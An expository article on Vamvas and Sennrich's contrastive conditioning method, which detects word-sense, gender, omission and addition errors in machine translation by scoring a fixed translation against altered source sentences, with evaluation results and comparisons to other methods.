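# Vamvas and Sennrich on Detecting Translation Errors with Contrastive Conditioning

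## Judging a translation by changing its source sentence

Contrastive conditioning is a way to find errors in a machine translation without a correct translation to compare it with. Jannis Vamvas, an academic associate at the University of Zurich, and Rico Sennrich, an associate professor there who co-supervised his doctorate, introduced it in 2021 to test whether systems choose the right sense or gender for a word. In 2022 they extended it to omitted and added content. The method keeps the translation fixed and changes the source sentence. A translation model computes how probable the translation is given each version of the source, and the differences between these probabilities are evidence of what the translation does or doesn't convey.

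### Why references are a problem

Machine translations now read well even when they are wrong. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is flawless, but "I" should be "we" and "Spanish" should be "Italian", and a reader who knows no Italian can't tell.

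The traditional way to check a machine translation is to compare it with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. References cost money, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. Outside research there is usually no reference, because people use translation services for texts, such as letters, that nobody has translated yet.

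Reference-free evaluation uses only the source and the translation. One option is to train a quality estimation model, which predicts translation errors or quality scores, but this requires human ratings or artificially made errors. Vamvas and Sennrich instead use numbers that any ordinary translation model already computes. The problem is still open. In the 2025 evaluation that Lavie and colleagues organised, automatic evaluators were still vulnerable to fluent text that had little to do with the source.

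### The probability of a translation

A neural translation model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the tokens so far. When the model translates, a search program uses these probabilities to pick a likely continuation. The same model can also score an existing text, whether a person or another system wrote it. To do this, a program feeds in the text token by token and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next.

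For a source X and a translation Y, the score is the average log-probability of the tokens:

$$\text{score}(Y|X) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

Here |Y| is the number of tokens in the translation, y_i is the token at position i, and y_{<i} is all the tokens before it. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole translation, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Dividing by the length keeps long translations from scoring badly just because they have more tokens. The highest possible score is 0, and less probable translations have more negative scores.

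Take the source "She sleeps well" and the German translation "Sie schläft gut". Suppose the model gives *Sie* a probability of 0.6, then *schläft* 0.5, then *gut* 0.8 (invented numbers). The score is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, (−0.511 − 0.693 − 0.223) / 3 = −0.476.

A score of −0.476 reveals very little on its own about whether a translation is good. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, give an example using Prism-src, a metric that consists of this kind of average log-probability. In the German source, a man isn't ill but only has a mighty *Kater*, a word that means both "tomcat" and "hangover". A human translator wrote "he only has quite a hangover", which scored −1.6. The translation "he has only one powerful cat" scored −0.4, because Deutsch and colleagues had found it by searching for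 the output with the highest probability under the metric's underlying model. Human phrasing is less predictable, so it scores lower even when it is right. No fixed threshold will therefore separate good translations from bad ones, but one can compare two scores while holding everything except one detail constant.

### Two translations, one source

The older way of making such a comparison keeps the source sentence fixed and varies the translation. In *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, Sennrich (2016) built a test set of about 97,000 English–German contrastive pairs, each made up of a correct human translation and a copy with one small error. Sennrich used simple rules to introduce the errors, such as deleting a negation or making a singular verb plural. For "the timing is uncertain", the correct translation has *unsicher* ("uncertain") and the altered copy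 has *sicher* ("certain"). The system under test scores both, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct translation scores higher.

The pairs revealed differences that BLEU, the usual metric, had missed. BLEU counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Sennrich compared three systems whose BLEU scores on the 2016 test data were within 0.7 points of each other. On verbs more than 15 words from their subject, the system that wrote in word pieces was 90.7% accurate, while the two that wrote letter by letter were 85.2% and 82.3% accurate.

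Sennrich described a limitation of these pairs in the same paper. Both sentences in a pair are prepared in advance, and the system might never have produced either. One source sentence reads "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half." The human translator had put the object first, which German allows, and the tested model failed the item by giving a slightly better score to a copy of that translation with an ungrammatical plural verb. When the same model translated the sentence freely, it used ordinary word order and got the verb right.

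In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) examined how much this matters in practice by testing claims they had good reason to think false. One was that English–German systems constantly use the vague noun *Ding* ("thing"), as Germans do in casual speech. Real systems hardly ever do this. Vamvas and Sennrich replaced a random noun in each of a set of human reference translations with *Ding*. They then had large models, and small "distilled" models that had learned from the large models' translations, score each original and its altered version. On a sound test, both kinds of model should have scored nearly 100%.

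The large models preferred the correct version in 99.1% of pairs, but the distilled ones did so in only 94.7%. The distilled systems don't actually write *Ding* where it doesn't belong, so the second figure is a false positive. Taken at face value, it would mean that they make this error in about one sentence out of twenty.

One example shows how a model can score a nonsensical translation higher than a correct one. The source is "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." A distilled model's own translation used *Ausschuss* for the committee and *Ernennung* for the appointment, and scored −0.09. The human translator chose *Gremium* and *Personalie*, which are good words but improbable for this model, and that version scored −3.61. Replacing *Personalie* with *Ding* made the sentence nonsensical but raised the score to −2.34. Contrastive pairs have this weakness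 because the model must rank the two sentences even when it would be very unlikely to write either, and it can't reject both.

Vamvas and Sennrich then repeated the experiment with pairs made from the output of commercial translation systems, which is much closer to what the tested models would produce. Accuracy on *Ding* rose to 99.9% for the large models and 98.7% for the distilled ones. But the large models' accuracy was only 87.7% on pairs in which the translation left out a whole clause, a mistake that systems do make.

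Machine-written pairs solve much of the problem, but somebody still has to prepare them for every target language. The system under test also has to output its probabilities, which commercial services that return only a finished translation don't do.

### One translation, two sources

Vamvas and Sennrich avoided both difficulties in *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT* (2021) by keeping the translation fixed and varying the source. The system under test translates the original sentence. The experimenter prepares two or more versions of the source that differ in one respect, and a translation model, called the evaluator model, scores the system's output against each version. The evaluator is normally a different model from the system that produced the translation.

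Suppose a system has translated "She sleeps badly" as "Sie schläft gut". Given the altered source "She sleeps well", the evaluator's score for this translation is −0.476, as calculated above. Given the real source, *Sie* and *schläft* keep their probabilities, but the probability of *gut* drops to 0.02 (also invented) and the score falls to −1.705. The higher score with the altered source is good evidence of a translation error, and the comparison doesn't require a German reference translation.

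Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, state the general principle with some caution: a translation that becomes more probable under a counterfactual source *might* be inadequate. What kind of error the comparison can reveal depends on the alteration. To check gender, the 2021 paper inserts a disambiguation cue such as "female" before "doctor"; to look for omissions, the 2022 paper deletes phrases from the source. (There is also a small difference in the arithmetic. The 2021 paper averages the token probabilities themselves, where the 2022 paper averages their logarithms. In both, a higher score means a better fit.)

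Comparing scores across versions of the source also makes the *Kater* problem much less serious. An unusual phrase lowers a translation's score under every version, so its effect largely cancels out. One compares the probability of "one powerful cat" when the German source makes the animal explicit with its probability when the source makes the hangover explicit, rather than with the probability of a human's "quite a hangover". The cancellation is only approximate, since adding or deleting a word can make the source itself awkward, which may shift the score for reasons unrelated to the error.

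Because the method changes the source sentence instead of the translation, the tester needs only the system's output text, so the method also works on commercial services. It examines the translation a user would actually receive, which removes the gap between scoring and free generation for the tested system. The altered sentences are all in the source language, so one set can serve many target languages, provided that an evaluator model exists for each.

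A drawback is that the verdict now depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator has never learned a word's second sense, changing the source to bring out that sense may barely change the score. Deutsch and colleagues raise a broader concern. They argue that every reference-free metric amounts to using one text-generating model to evaluate another, and that such a metric will favour systems similar to its underlying model. They recommend using these metrics to diagnose how systems behave, not to measure progress. Contrastive conditioning fits that recommendation fairly well, since it tests one specific property of a translation rather than grading the whole.

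Vamvas and Sennrich tested how much the choice of evaluator matters. They ranked 27 translation systems separately with each of three or four evaluators and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order. The average agreement ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the task and language pair. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evaluators came from a single research team and differed in their random starting values, so they probably shared many of the same weaknesses. A quite different model might have ranked the systems differently.

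A more practical restriction is that someone must be able to write the altered source. This is easy enough for a word with two senses, because one added word usually makes clear which is meant. Vamvas and Sennrich concede that a suitable cue might be hard to create for other kinds of error.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Evaluating an error detector requires counting both the correct translations it flags and the errors it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags.

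Imagine 100 translated sentences, 10 of which contain an error. A detector flags 8 sentences, and 6 of those really are wrong. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. F1 combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

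F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard to get a high F1 by doing well on only one. A detector that flags all 100 sentences has perfect recall, but its precision is 10% and its F1 is only about 0.18. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a detector that never flags anything is correct on 90 of the 100 sentences but finds no errors.

Which failure is worse depends on the use. A translator who must check every flagged phrase will soon lose patience with low precision, while someone checking a medical leaflet would accept many false alarms to avoid missing an error. High precision and high recall are hard to achieve together even for recent systems, and in 2025 Lavie and colleagues listed balancing the two as a persistent challenge.

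## Checking word sense and gender in translations

Vamvas and Sennrich first used contrastive conditioning to check word sense and gender in translations. An English speaker can mention a doctor without revealing the doctor's gender, but a German translator usually has to choose between *Arzt* (male) and *Ärztin* (female), and the only clue may be a pronoun later in the sentence. Translators also have to choose when a word has several senses. For example, a "starter" is a *Vorspeise* on a menu and an *Anlasser* in a car.

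### One translation under two cues

Take the sentence "The assistant asked the doctor if she needs any help", in which "she" is the doctor. The check has four steps:

1. The system under test translates the sentence as it stands.
2. The experimenter writes altered versions of the source, each with a disambiguation cue. "The [female] doctor" agrees with the pronoun, and "the [male] doctor" contradicts it.
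3. The evaluator model scores the translation given each version. If there are several correct cues, only the highest of their scores counts, and the same goes for the incorrect cues.
4. The experimenter combines the two scores into a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{correct}}}{\text{score}_{\text{correct}} + \text{score}_{\text{incorrect}}}$$

The scores are averages of the token probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1, and a ratio above 0.5 means that the translation fits the correct cue better. (Average log-probabilities wouldn't work in this formula. They are negative, so the better fit would get the lower ratio.)

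A translation with *Ärztin* scores .794 with the correct cue and .745 with the incorrect one, which gives .794 / (.794 + .745) = .516. Vamvas and Sennrich tried this on several translations that they had written by hand:

| How the translation renders "the doctor" | Score with "[female]" | Score with "[male]" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *die Ärztin* (female) | .794 | .745 | .516 |
| *die Doktorin* (female) | .645 | .599 | .519 |
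| *den Arzt* (male) | .765 | .814 | .484 |
| *die ärztliche Fachperson* (neutral, "the medical specialist") | .404 | .393 | .507 |
| leaves the doctor out | .610 | .607 | .501 |

With the correct cue, the wrong translation with *Arzt* scores .765 and the right translation with *Doktorin* scores .645, so that column alone would favor the wrong one. The ratio ranks them correctly because it compares each translation's score only with the same translation's score under the incorrect cue.

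The evaluator doesn't have to be good at the task it is checking. Vamvas and Sennrich used an ensemble, a group of models that score together, which Facebook's AI lab had built for a 2019 translation competition. When they tested three of its English–German models as translators, the models were only 50% to 66% accurate on sentences about women. A translator has to work out who "she" is, which can be hard. The evaluator sees "[female]" right next to the noun, so it only has to have learned that *Ärztin* is a word for a woman.

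### Small margins and how to weight them

All five ratios in the table are within .02 of one half. The scores are averages over the whole sentence, and only a few tokens depend on the doctor's gender. A ratio of .9 would require the average token probability to be nine times higher with the correct cue, which can't happen when most tokens are about equally probable with either cue.

Word sense errors can produce wider margins. One system translated "plate" in "There's no van in West Virginia with the 2H7 sequence on its plate" as *Teller*, a plate for food. The translation scored .56 when the source had "number plate" and .76 when it had "dessert plate". The ratio of the first score to the sum of both is about .42.

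The simplest measure of a system's accuracy is the share of its translations with a ratio above 0.5. But this would count both the gender-neutral translation (.507) and the one that leaves out the doctor (.501) as correct, even though differences this small are hardly more than noise. Vamvas and Sennrich found that translations with ratios near 0.5 tended to be hard for people to judge too, because they kept the ambiguity of the source or skipped the ambiguous word. So they treated the distance from 0.5 as the evaluator's confidence and gave less weight to the doubtful cases.

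To weight the n translations in each category, such as sentences about women, the experimenter sorts them by how far their ratios are from 0.5, farthest first. Each translation gets a weight proportional to n minus its rank. For example, if a category has four translations with ratios of .519, .484, .507 and .501, their weights are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three of the four ratios are above 0.5, so the unweighted accuracy is 75%, while the weighted accuracy is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 67%.

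The tiny margins are not a problem because only their order matters. Ranking each category separately also prevents a category with clear margins from outweighing one with narrow margins. However, weighted accuracy is no longer the share of translations a system gets right, and weighting doesn't help when the evaluator is confident and wrong.

### Finding cues for word senses

For gender, the same two adjectives work as cues in every sentence. The test set is WinoMT, which Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues released in 2019. It has 3,888 English sentences, each with an occupation and a pronoun that refers to it. Vamvas and Sennrich left out the 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun and used WinoMT's gender labels to decide which cue was correct.

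Word senses take more work, because a cue for "starter" doesn't help with "plate". The test set for word senses is MuCoW, which Alessandro Raganato and colleagues built automatically from existing translations. The version used in this study has 3,337 sentences for translation into German and 1,814 for Russian. MuCoW represents each sense of an English word by a cluster of words in the target language.

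To find cues, Vamvas and Sennrich put a blank before the ambiguous word in MuCoW's source sentences and had RoBERTa, a masked language model (one trained to guess hidden words), predict words to fill it. For each sense, they kept the ten words most probable in sentences with that sense but not in the others, and ten with the opposite pattern. They tested these on MuCoW's reference translations and kept the three correct and three incorrect cues that best separated right translations from wrong ones. This produced sensible pairs such as "dinner starter" and "motor starter", along with a few clumsy cues such as "stress strain".

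The 2021 paper calls the method reference-free, which is true for gender. For word sense, only the scoring step is reference-free, because choosing the cues involved reference translations in each target language. This also weakens the claim that one set of altered sources can serve many languages, since cues that work well with German references might not be the best for Russian. An English speaker could write the cues by hand without references, but it would then be harder to know whether the cues worked.

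### Agreement with human judges

The usual alternative to contrastive conditioning is pattern matching. On MuCoW, a program searches the translation for words from the right or wrong cluster. No list of acceptable words is complete, and in a 2020 evaluation this approach left 20% to 28% of translations undecided. On WinoMT, a program finds the German or Russian word for the occupation and checks its grammatical gender. Grammatical gender can mislead, because *Wache* ("guard") is a feminine noun for a guard of either sex. For a translation with *Wache*, contrastive conditioning gave nearly equal scores of .57 and .56 with the two cues, which is about right for a neutral word.

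Vamvas and Sennrich had two language professionals judge up to 200 translations per task and language without knowing the automatic verdicts. They then calculated how often each method agreed with the human judgements:

| Test | Pattern matching | Contrastive conditioning | Contrastive conditioning, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense, German | 83.8% | 80.6% | 88.0% |
| Word sense, Russian | 89.7% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
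| Gender, German | 86.3% | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Gender, Russian | 75.5% | 72.7% | 78.2% |

Without weighting, contrastive conditioning beats pattern matching only on German gender. With weighting it does better on every test, but the comparison is uneven, because every sentence counted equally for pattern matching while contrastive conditioning's doubtful cases counted for less. The last column does show that the evaluator's confidence is informative, since agreement rose by about five to seven points on every test when confident verdicts counted for more.

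A different bias favours pattern matching in the two word-sense rows. The professionals judged only the MuCoW translations that pattern matching had left unclassified. Vamvas and Sennrich assumed that pattern matching had classified the rest correctly, so contrastive conditioning was marked wrong whenever its result differed. Its unweighted deficits of three or four points might shrink or disappear if people judged every sentence.

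The Russian gender results deserve little weight. Russian speakers use masculine nouns for many occupations regardless of the person's gender, so the annotators had to decide whether such a noun "conveys" a male doctor. Their agreement was only 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2.8-point gap between the unweighted methods also amounts to at most six sentences.

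The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on German gender, with a kappa of 0.95, which makes the 92.7% the best evidence for the method. However, their agreement with the human labels that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected for some of the same translations was just 0.27 and 0.30. Different instructions may explain this, since Vamvas and Sennrich told their annotators to judge only the occupation noun and its article and to ignore any pronouns.

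### What distillation does to rare senses

Vamvas and Sennrich then used the method to study distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's translations instead of human ones. Small students can translate almost as well as a large teacher, so distillation appeals to companies that translate a lot of text. The worry was that a student would overuse common word senses because its teacher's translations had already lost many of the rare ones.

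The training data gave this some support. Among German translations of "doctor", male forms made up 77.8% in the human translations, 83.5% in the teachers' and 85.1% in the students'. Female forms fell from 2.0% to 1.4% and then 1.1%. Across all the occupations they searched for, male forms rose from 39.4% to 44.5% and then 45.2%, while female forms fell from 3.6% to 3.4% and then 3.3%. Most of the increase in male forms was matched by a fall in the large group of neutral, rare and unidentified translations, so these counts don't mean that models were changing many women into men. The counts also don't measure how many translations were wrong, because many sentences don't specify anyone's gender.

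Vamvas and Sennrich trained three teacher models from scratch for each language pair and took three more from Facebook's models. For each teacher, they trained students of three sizes, with about 270, 51 and 18 million parameters. For comparison, they also trained models of the two smaller sizes on the human translations. They scored each model by its accuracy on the category where it did worse, which was rare senses on MuCoW and women on WinoMT.

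Vamvas and Sennrich fitted a linear regression to these results. The explanatory variables were the model's BLEU score, which a single wrong noun barely changes, and whether the model was a distilled student.

| Test | Effect of one more BLEU point | Effect of distillation at equal BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Rare senses, German | +1.78 | −6.47 |
| Rare senses, Russian | +1.39 | −2.14 |
| Women, German | +5.00 | −7.56 |
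| Women, Russian | +2.52 | −5.21 |

All eight coefficients are statistically significant at the 5% level. The first row means that a distilled English–German model is expected to be about 6.5 percentage points less accurate on rare senses than an undistilled model with the same BLEU score.

BLEU can even rise while accuracy on women falls. The three Russian teachers trained from scratch averaged a BLEU score of 26.4 and an accuracy on women of 19.8%. Their largest students averaged a higher BLEU score, 28.3, but were only 9.4% accurate on women. Every Russian model in the study did worse on women than guessing would have.

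The coefficients do not, however, measure how much distillation harms a given model. Among English–German models with 51 million parameters, those trained on human translations averaged 34.0 BLEU, while those distilled from the teachers trained from scratch averaged 35.7. The distilled models were also more accurate on women (21.5% against 15.1%) and about as accurate on rare senses (60.1% against 60.4%). Part of the negative effect probably arises because a distilled model often has the same BLEU score as a larger undistilled one. Someone who picks a model by its BLEU score will still tend to overrate distilled models on rare senses and on women.

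### Errors in newer systems

Much larger models still mistranslated rare word senses a few years later. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024), in *DIBIMT*, tested how well 22 systems translated 667 English sentences, each with an ambiguous word, into eight languages. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", for example, it would be wrong to translate "shot" into German as *Injektion*. They checked the translations against lists of good and bad words that annotators had compiled by hand. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 71.1%. The commercial service DeepL reached 65.7% and Google Translate 56.9%.

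These sentences are deliberately hard, with words that have more than ten senses on average, so the figures don't describe ordinary text. When a system translated a word in the wrong sense, that sense was more common than the right one about three times out of four. Vamvas and Sennrich had studied the same tendency in distilled models.

The study also shows how much pattern matching depends on its word lists. Martelli and colleagues had annotators go through unmatched translations and add the missing words to the lists. This raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 48.7% to 71.1%, although its translations had not changed, and a quarter of them still matched nothing. Contrastive conditioning has an advantage here because it can evaluate any wording.

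GPT-4 produced its translations in November 2023, and today's best models would very likely do better. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had 57 language models pick the right sense of a word in an English sentence from a dictionary's list. The leading models were about 95% accurate. Picking from a list is easier than translating, but few of the remaining translation errors can come from simply misunderstanding the English word.

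The evidence on gender is less encouraging, though it too comes mostly from older models. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, tested three related language models with 7 billion parameters on WinoMT, translating from English into Italian. The best was TowerInstruct, whose developers trained it on translation and then on following instructions. It gave the correct gender for 72.9% of the men and 52.0% of the women. For Llama 2, the general-purpose model it is based on, the figures were 80.8% and 23.3%.

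Manna and colleagues also altered the source sentence, but differently from contrastive conditioning. They swapped "he" and "she", had the model translate both versions, and gave credit only if both translations had the right gender. A model that ignores the pronoun can score 50% on ordinary accuracy but gets zero on this test. TowerInstruct scored 36.7% and Llama 2 13.1%, while mBART, an older and much smaller translation model, scored 38.5%. When the pronoun was changed to "they", nothing in the sentence indicated a gender, but TowerInstruct still used masculine forms in 75.2% of the translations with an identifiable gender.

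Newer systems also make gender mistakes, at least occasionally. In translations that Manna and colleagues obtained from ChatGPT in September 2025, a male housekeeper became the feminine *la governante* and a female farmer became the masculine *il contadino*, even though pronouns indicated their gender.

Contrastive conditioning could catch both of these errors, because the source contains the answer. It has no correct cue to use when the source doesn't indicate gender, as in a first-person product review. Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski (2025), in *GENDER1PERSON*, found that even systems that were balanced overall on such reviews favoured men or women depending on the type of product. Translation companies have started to let users choose the gender. According to Michal Měchura in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)* (2026), Google,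 Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have all introduced features that rewrite a translation for a different gender or form of address.

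## Finding omitted and added content

A disambiguation cue helps only when the experimenter knows in advance which word might be mistranslated. Omissions are harder to anticipate, because a translation system can drop any phrase in any sentence. People who check machine translations have found omissions in many languages, usually more often than additions. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) lists omissions among the problems that still occur when large language models translate whole documents.

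Vamvas and Sennrich based their 2022 method on the idea that a good translation uses as little information as possible, and as much as necessary, to convey the source. If a translation leaves something out, it should fit a shortened source better than the full one. If it contains something extra, a shortened translation would convey the source better. A program can test for both by deleting phrases from the source or the translation and comparing scores.

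### Deleting one phrase at a time

Suppose a system translates "Please exit the plane after landing" as "Bitte verlassen Sie das Flugzeug", which leaves out "after landing". The check for omissions has four steps:

1. A parser, which is a program that works out grammatical structure, arranges the source sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on.
2. From this tree, the program lists the phrases that the translation might lack.
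3. It deletes each of these phrases in turn, which gives a set of partial sources.
4. The evaluator model scores the translation given the full source and given each partial source. If the translation scores higher without a phrase, the program flags that phrase as an omission.

The evaluator was mBART50, a publicly available model that translates between English and dozens of other languages.

A phrase must meet three conditions to be on the list. It must be a complete subtree, meaning a word together with everything that depends on it. Its words must be adjacent in the sentence. It must also contain a common noun, proper noun, main verb, adjective, numeral, adverb or interjection. In the example, "the plane" and "after landing" both qualify. "Plane" alone doesn't, because "the" depends on it, and "the" alone doesn't, because articles aren't one of these word classes.

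Deleting each word separately would make the parser unnecessary, but it would treat every word as an independent unit of meaning and waste time on articles and prepositions that often have no counterpart in the other language. Vamvas and Sennrich chose the word classes by looking at typical coverage errors (omissions and additions) in the output of one translation system, and they then left that system out of the test.

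Vamvas and Sennrich give an example in which the German translation omits "after landing". They use scores between 0 and 1 instead of logarithms, which doesn't change the order of the scores. The translation scores 0.34 given the full source and 0.72 when "after landing" is deleted from the source. The other two deletions lower the score to 0.14 and 0.20, so the program flags only "after landing".

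When the source contains "after landing", a likely continuation after *das Flugzeug* is *nach der Landung*, so the evaluator gives a low probability to the full stop that comes next in the translation. Deleting the phrase from the source raises the score because the full stop is then likely. Deleting "the plane" instead lowers the score, because nothing in the source then supports *das Flugzeug*.

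This method flags an error whenever deleting a phrase raises the score at all. The 2021 method gave less weight to narrow margins, but here a tiny accidental increase is enough to cause a false alarm. A false alarm is more likely in a long sentence, which has more phrases to delete.

### Looking for additions in reverse

The translation "Aber sie haben nicht gegen ein Team wie uns gespielt" adds "against a team like us" to the source "But they haven't played". To find the addition, the program has to delete phrases from the German. It could then use an English–German evaluator to check whether the shortened translation scores higher than the full one. But deleting a phrase can leave broken German, which gets a low probability whatever it means, so the program could miss an addition just because the sentence reads badly without it.

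Vamvas and Sennrich therefore reverse the translation direction. A German–English evaluator scores the English source given the full German translation, then given each partial one. If deleting a German phrase makes the English more probable, the program flags that phrase as an addition. The evaluator now scores an intact sentence, and the deletions affect only its input.

The input can still be ungrammatical, as it can in the search for omissions. Vamvas and Sennrich assume that the evaluator's probabilities are reliable anyway.

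### Accuracy on real errors

To test the method, Vamvas and Sennrich used English–German and Chinese–English translations by systems that had entered a 2020 competition. Markus Freitag and colleagues had asked professional translators to label the errors under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, which has separate categories for omissions and additions. Vamvas and Sennrich counted a flag as correct if at least one annotator had marked the same kind of error anywhere in the sentence, even on different words.

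Vamvas and Sennrich left out segments with several sentences, and segments whose annotators might have stopped early because they had reached the five-error limit. This probably removed some of the worst translations. The share of segments with an omission fell from 12.4% to 10.0% for English–German and from 24.0% to 17.7% for Chinese–English.

For comparison, they trained a quality estimation model of about the same size as mBART50 to label every word as good or bad. Training it required many examples of coverage errors, so they made synthetic ones. They deleted random phrases from news sentences and had a system translate both the full and shortened versions. They kept a pair of translations only if adding words to the shorter one could produce the longer one. Matching the full source with the short translation gives an omission, and matching the short source with the full translation gives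 an addition, like the one about the team above. The advantage of this method is that both translations are fluent.

The table shows the two methods' scores on the real errors, in percent. The rows for flagging every segment follow from the number of segments with each error. Of the 4,839 English–German segments, 484 have an omission and 162 have an addition. Of the 8,851 Chinese–English segments, 1,569 have an omission and 149 have an addition.

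| Error and language pair | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English–German | Supervised model | 40.3 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| | Contrastive conditioning | 22.3 | 18.8 | 20.4 |
| | Flagging every segment | 10.0 | 100 | 18.2 |
| Omissions, Chinese–English | Supervised model | 49.6 | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| | Contrastive conditioning | 25.8 | 62.0 | 36.5 |
| | Flagging every segment | 17.7 | 100 | 30.1 |
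| Additions, English–German | Supervised model | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| | Contrastive conditioning | 4.0 | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| | Flagging every segment | 3.3 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Additions, Chinese–English | Supervised model | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| | Contrastive conditioning | 1.7 | 40.6 | 3.4 |
| | Flagging every segment | 1.7 | 100 | 3.3 |

Contrastive conditioning has about twice the supervised model's F1 on omissions. Jain, Sarawagi and Tomar (2022) reproduced the result in *Quality Scoring of Source Words in Machine Translations*. They ran the published code on the same data and got F1 scores of 20.4 and 36.3.

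But F1 is a poor guide here. Flagging every segment would be useless to a translator, yet it also gets a much higher F1 on omissions than the supervised model does. The supervised model scores badly mainly because it flags few segments. Judging by its precision and recall, it flagged only about 70 English–German segments for omissions, while contrastive conditioning flagged about 400. The supervised model's flags were correct nearly twice as often.

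Vamvas and Sennrich write that their approach "clearly surpasses" the supervised model on omissions, but in their abstract they call the accuracy of the two methods comparable. Vamvas (2024) also calls accuracy on omissions comparable in *Model-based Evaluation of Multilinguality*, a summary of his doctoral thesis. "Comparable" seems fairer, since contrastive conditioning finds more omissions and the supervised model raises fewer false alarms. Determining which is better would require setting both to flag the same number of segments.

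A detector that picked segments at random would be right about omissions 10.0% of the time in English–German and 17.7% in Chinese–English, because those are the shares of segments with an omission. Contrastive conditioning reaches a precision of 22.3% and 25.8%, so its omission flags are informative, though less so in Chinese–English, where it flags more than two fifths of all segments.

Contrastive conditioning's addition flags are close to worthless because they are little better than chance. In English–German, it flagged about 600 segments and caught about 24 additions, while 600 random segments would have included about 20. In Chinese–English, it flagged roughly 40% of the segments and found 40.6% of the additions, as expected by chance. The supervised model's addition flags were about twice as precise as random ones or a little better, but it found only about five additions in English–German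 and seven in Chinese–English.

### Why synthetic errors reversed the ranking

Vamvas and Sennrich also tested both methods on synthetic errors that they had held back from training. There the supervised model won every comparison, mostly by a wide margin. These are the F1 scores on synthetic and real errors:

| Error and language pair | Supervised model, synthetic | Supervised model, real | Contrastive conditioning, synthetic | Contrastive conditioning, real |
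|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions, English–German | 95.3 | 10.6 | 88.9 | 20.4 |
| Omissions, Chinese–English | 67.7 | 15.9 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Additions, English–German | 98.4 | 4.0 | 82.9 | 6.3 |
| Additions, Chinese–English | 81.0 | 4.5 | 40.4 | 3.4 |

On English–German omissions, the supervised model found 96.6% of the synthetic errors but only 6.1% of the real ones. Omissions were almost as common in the real test (10.0% of segments) as in the synthetic one (13.7%), so rarity can't explain the gap. Vamvas and Sennrich conclude that the model didn't generalize well from synthetic errors to real ones. It had learned from tens of thousands of examples made the same way as the synthetic test, so it could do well on that test by recognizing what that method produces.

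Contrastive conditioning had no such training, but its F1 on English–German omissions also fell by more than three quarters. The synthetic errors probably suit it too. Each one is a whole missing phrase, which is what the program deletes, while a real omission may be a single adverb that not all annotators would mark. A test on synthetic errors alone would have overstated the accuracy of both methods and made the supervised model look like the obvious choice.

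### What the linguists made of the highlighted words

The MQM test could only check whether a flagged segment had an error somewhere. To find out whether the program had highlighted the right words, Vamvas and Sennrich hired two linguists for each language pair and showed each of them about 700 highlighted phrases. The linguists said whether each phrase was badly translated and then picked an explanation from a list.

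| Highlighted phrases that were | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Real omissions, among those flagged as omissions | 36.3% | 13.8% |
| Errors of any kind, among those flagged as omissions | 39.4% | 19.5% |
| Real additions, among those flagged as additions | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Errors of any kind, among those flagged as additions | 7.4% | 12.0% |

In their introduction, Vamvas and Sennrich report precision of 39% and 20% for omissions, but they count a flag as correct if the phrase contains any translation error. When only actual omissions count, precision is 36.3% and 13.8%.

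The English–German figure is higher than the 22.3% from the MQM test, even though the linguists applied a stricter standard. This is possible because the linguists confirmed errors that the professional annotators had missed. One source reads "UK's medical drug supply still uncertain in no-deal Brexit", and the German has only *medizinische Versorgung* ("medical supply"), which leaves out "drug". None of the three annotators had marked this. The linguist agreed that information was missing, though a reader could infer it or would find it trivial. All three annotators also overlooked an omission in a Chinese sentence about applications from Russian farming companies, where the system had dropped the word for "at present".

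The Chinese–English figure instead fell from 25.8% to 13.8%. Luck in the MQM test probably explains part of the drop. A program that flags two fifths of all segments will flag many that contain an omission somewhere other than in the highlighted words, and the MQM test counted those flags as correct.

These percentages are rough because the linguists didn't always agree. Their Cohen's kappa on whether a phrase was badly translated was 0.54 for English–German and 0.45 for Chinese–English. On the explanation, it was 0.32 for English–German and 0.13 for Chinese–English, so the division of the Chinese–English errors into omissions and other mistakes is especially doubtful.

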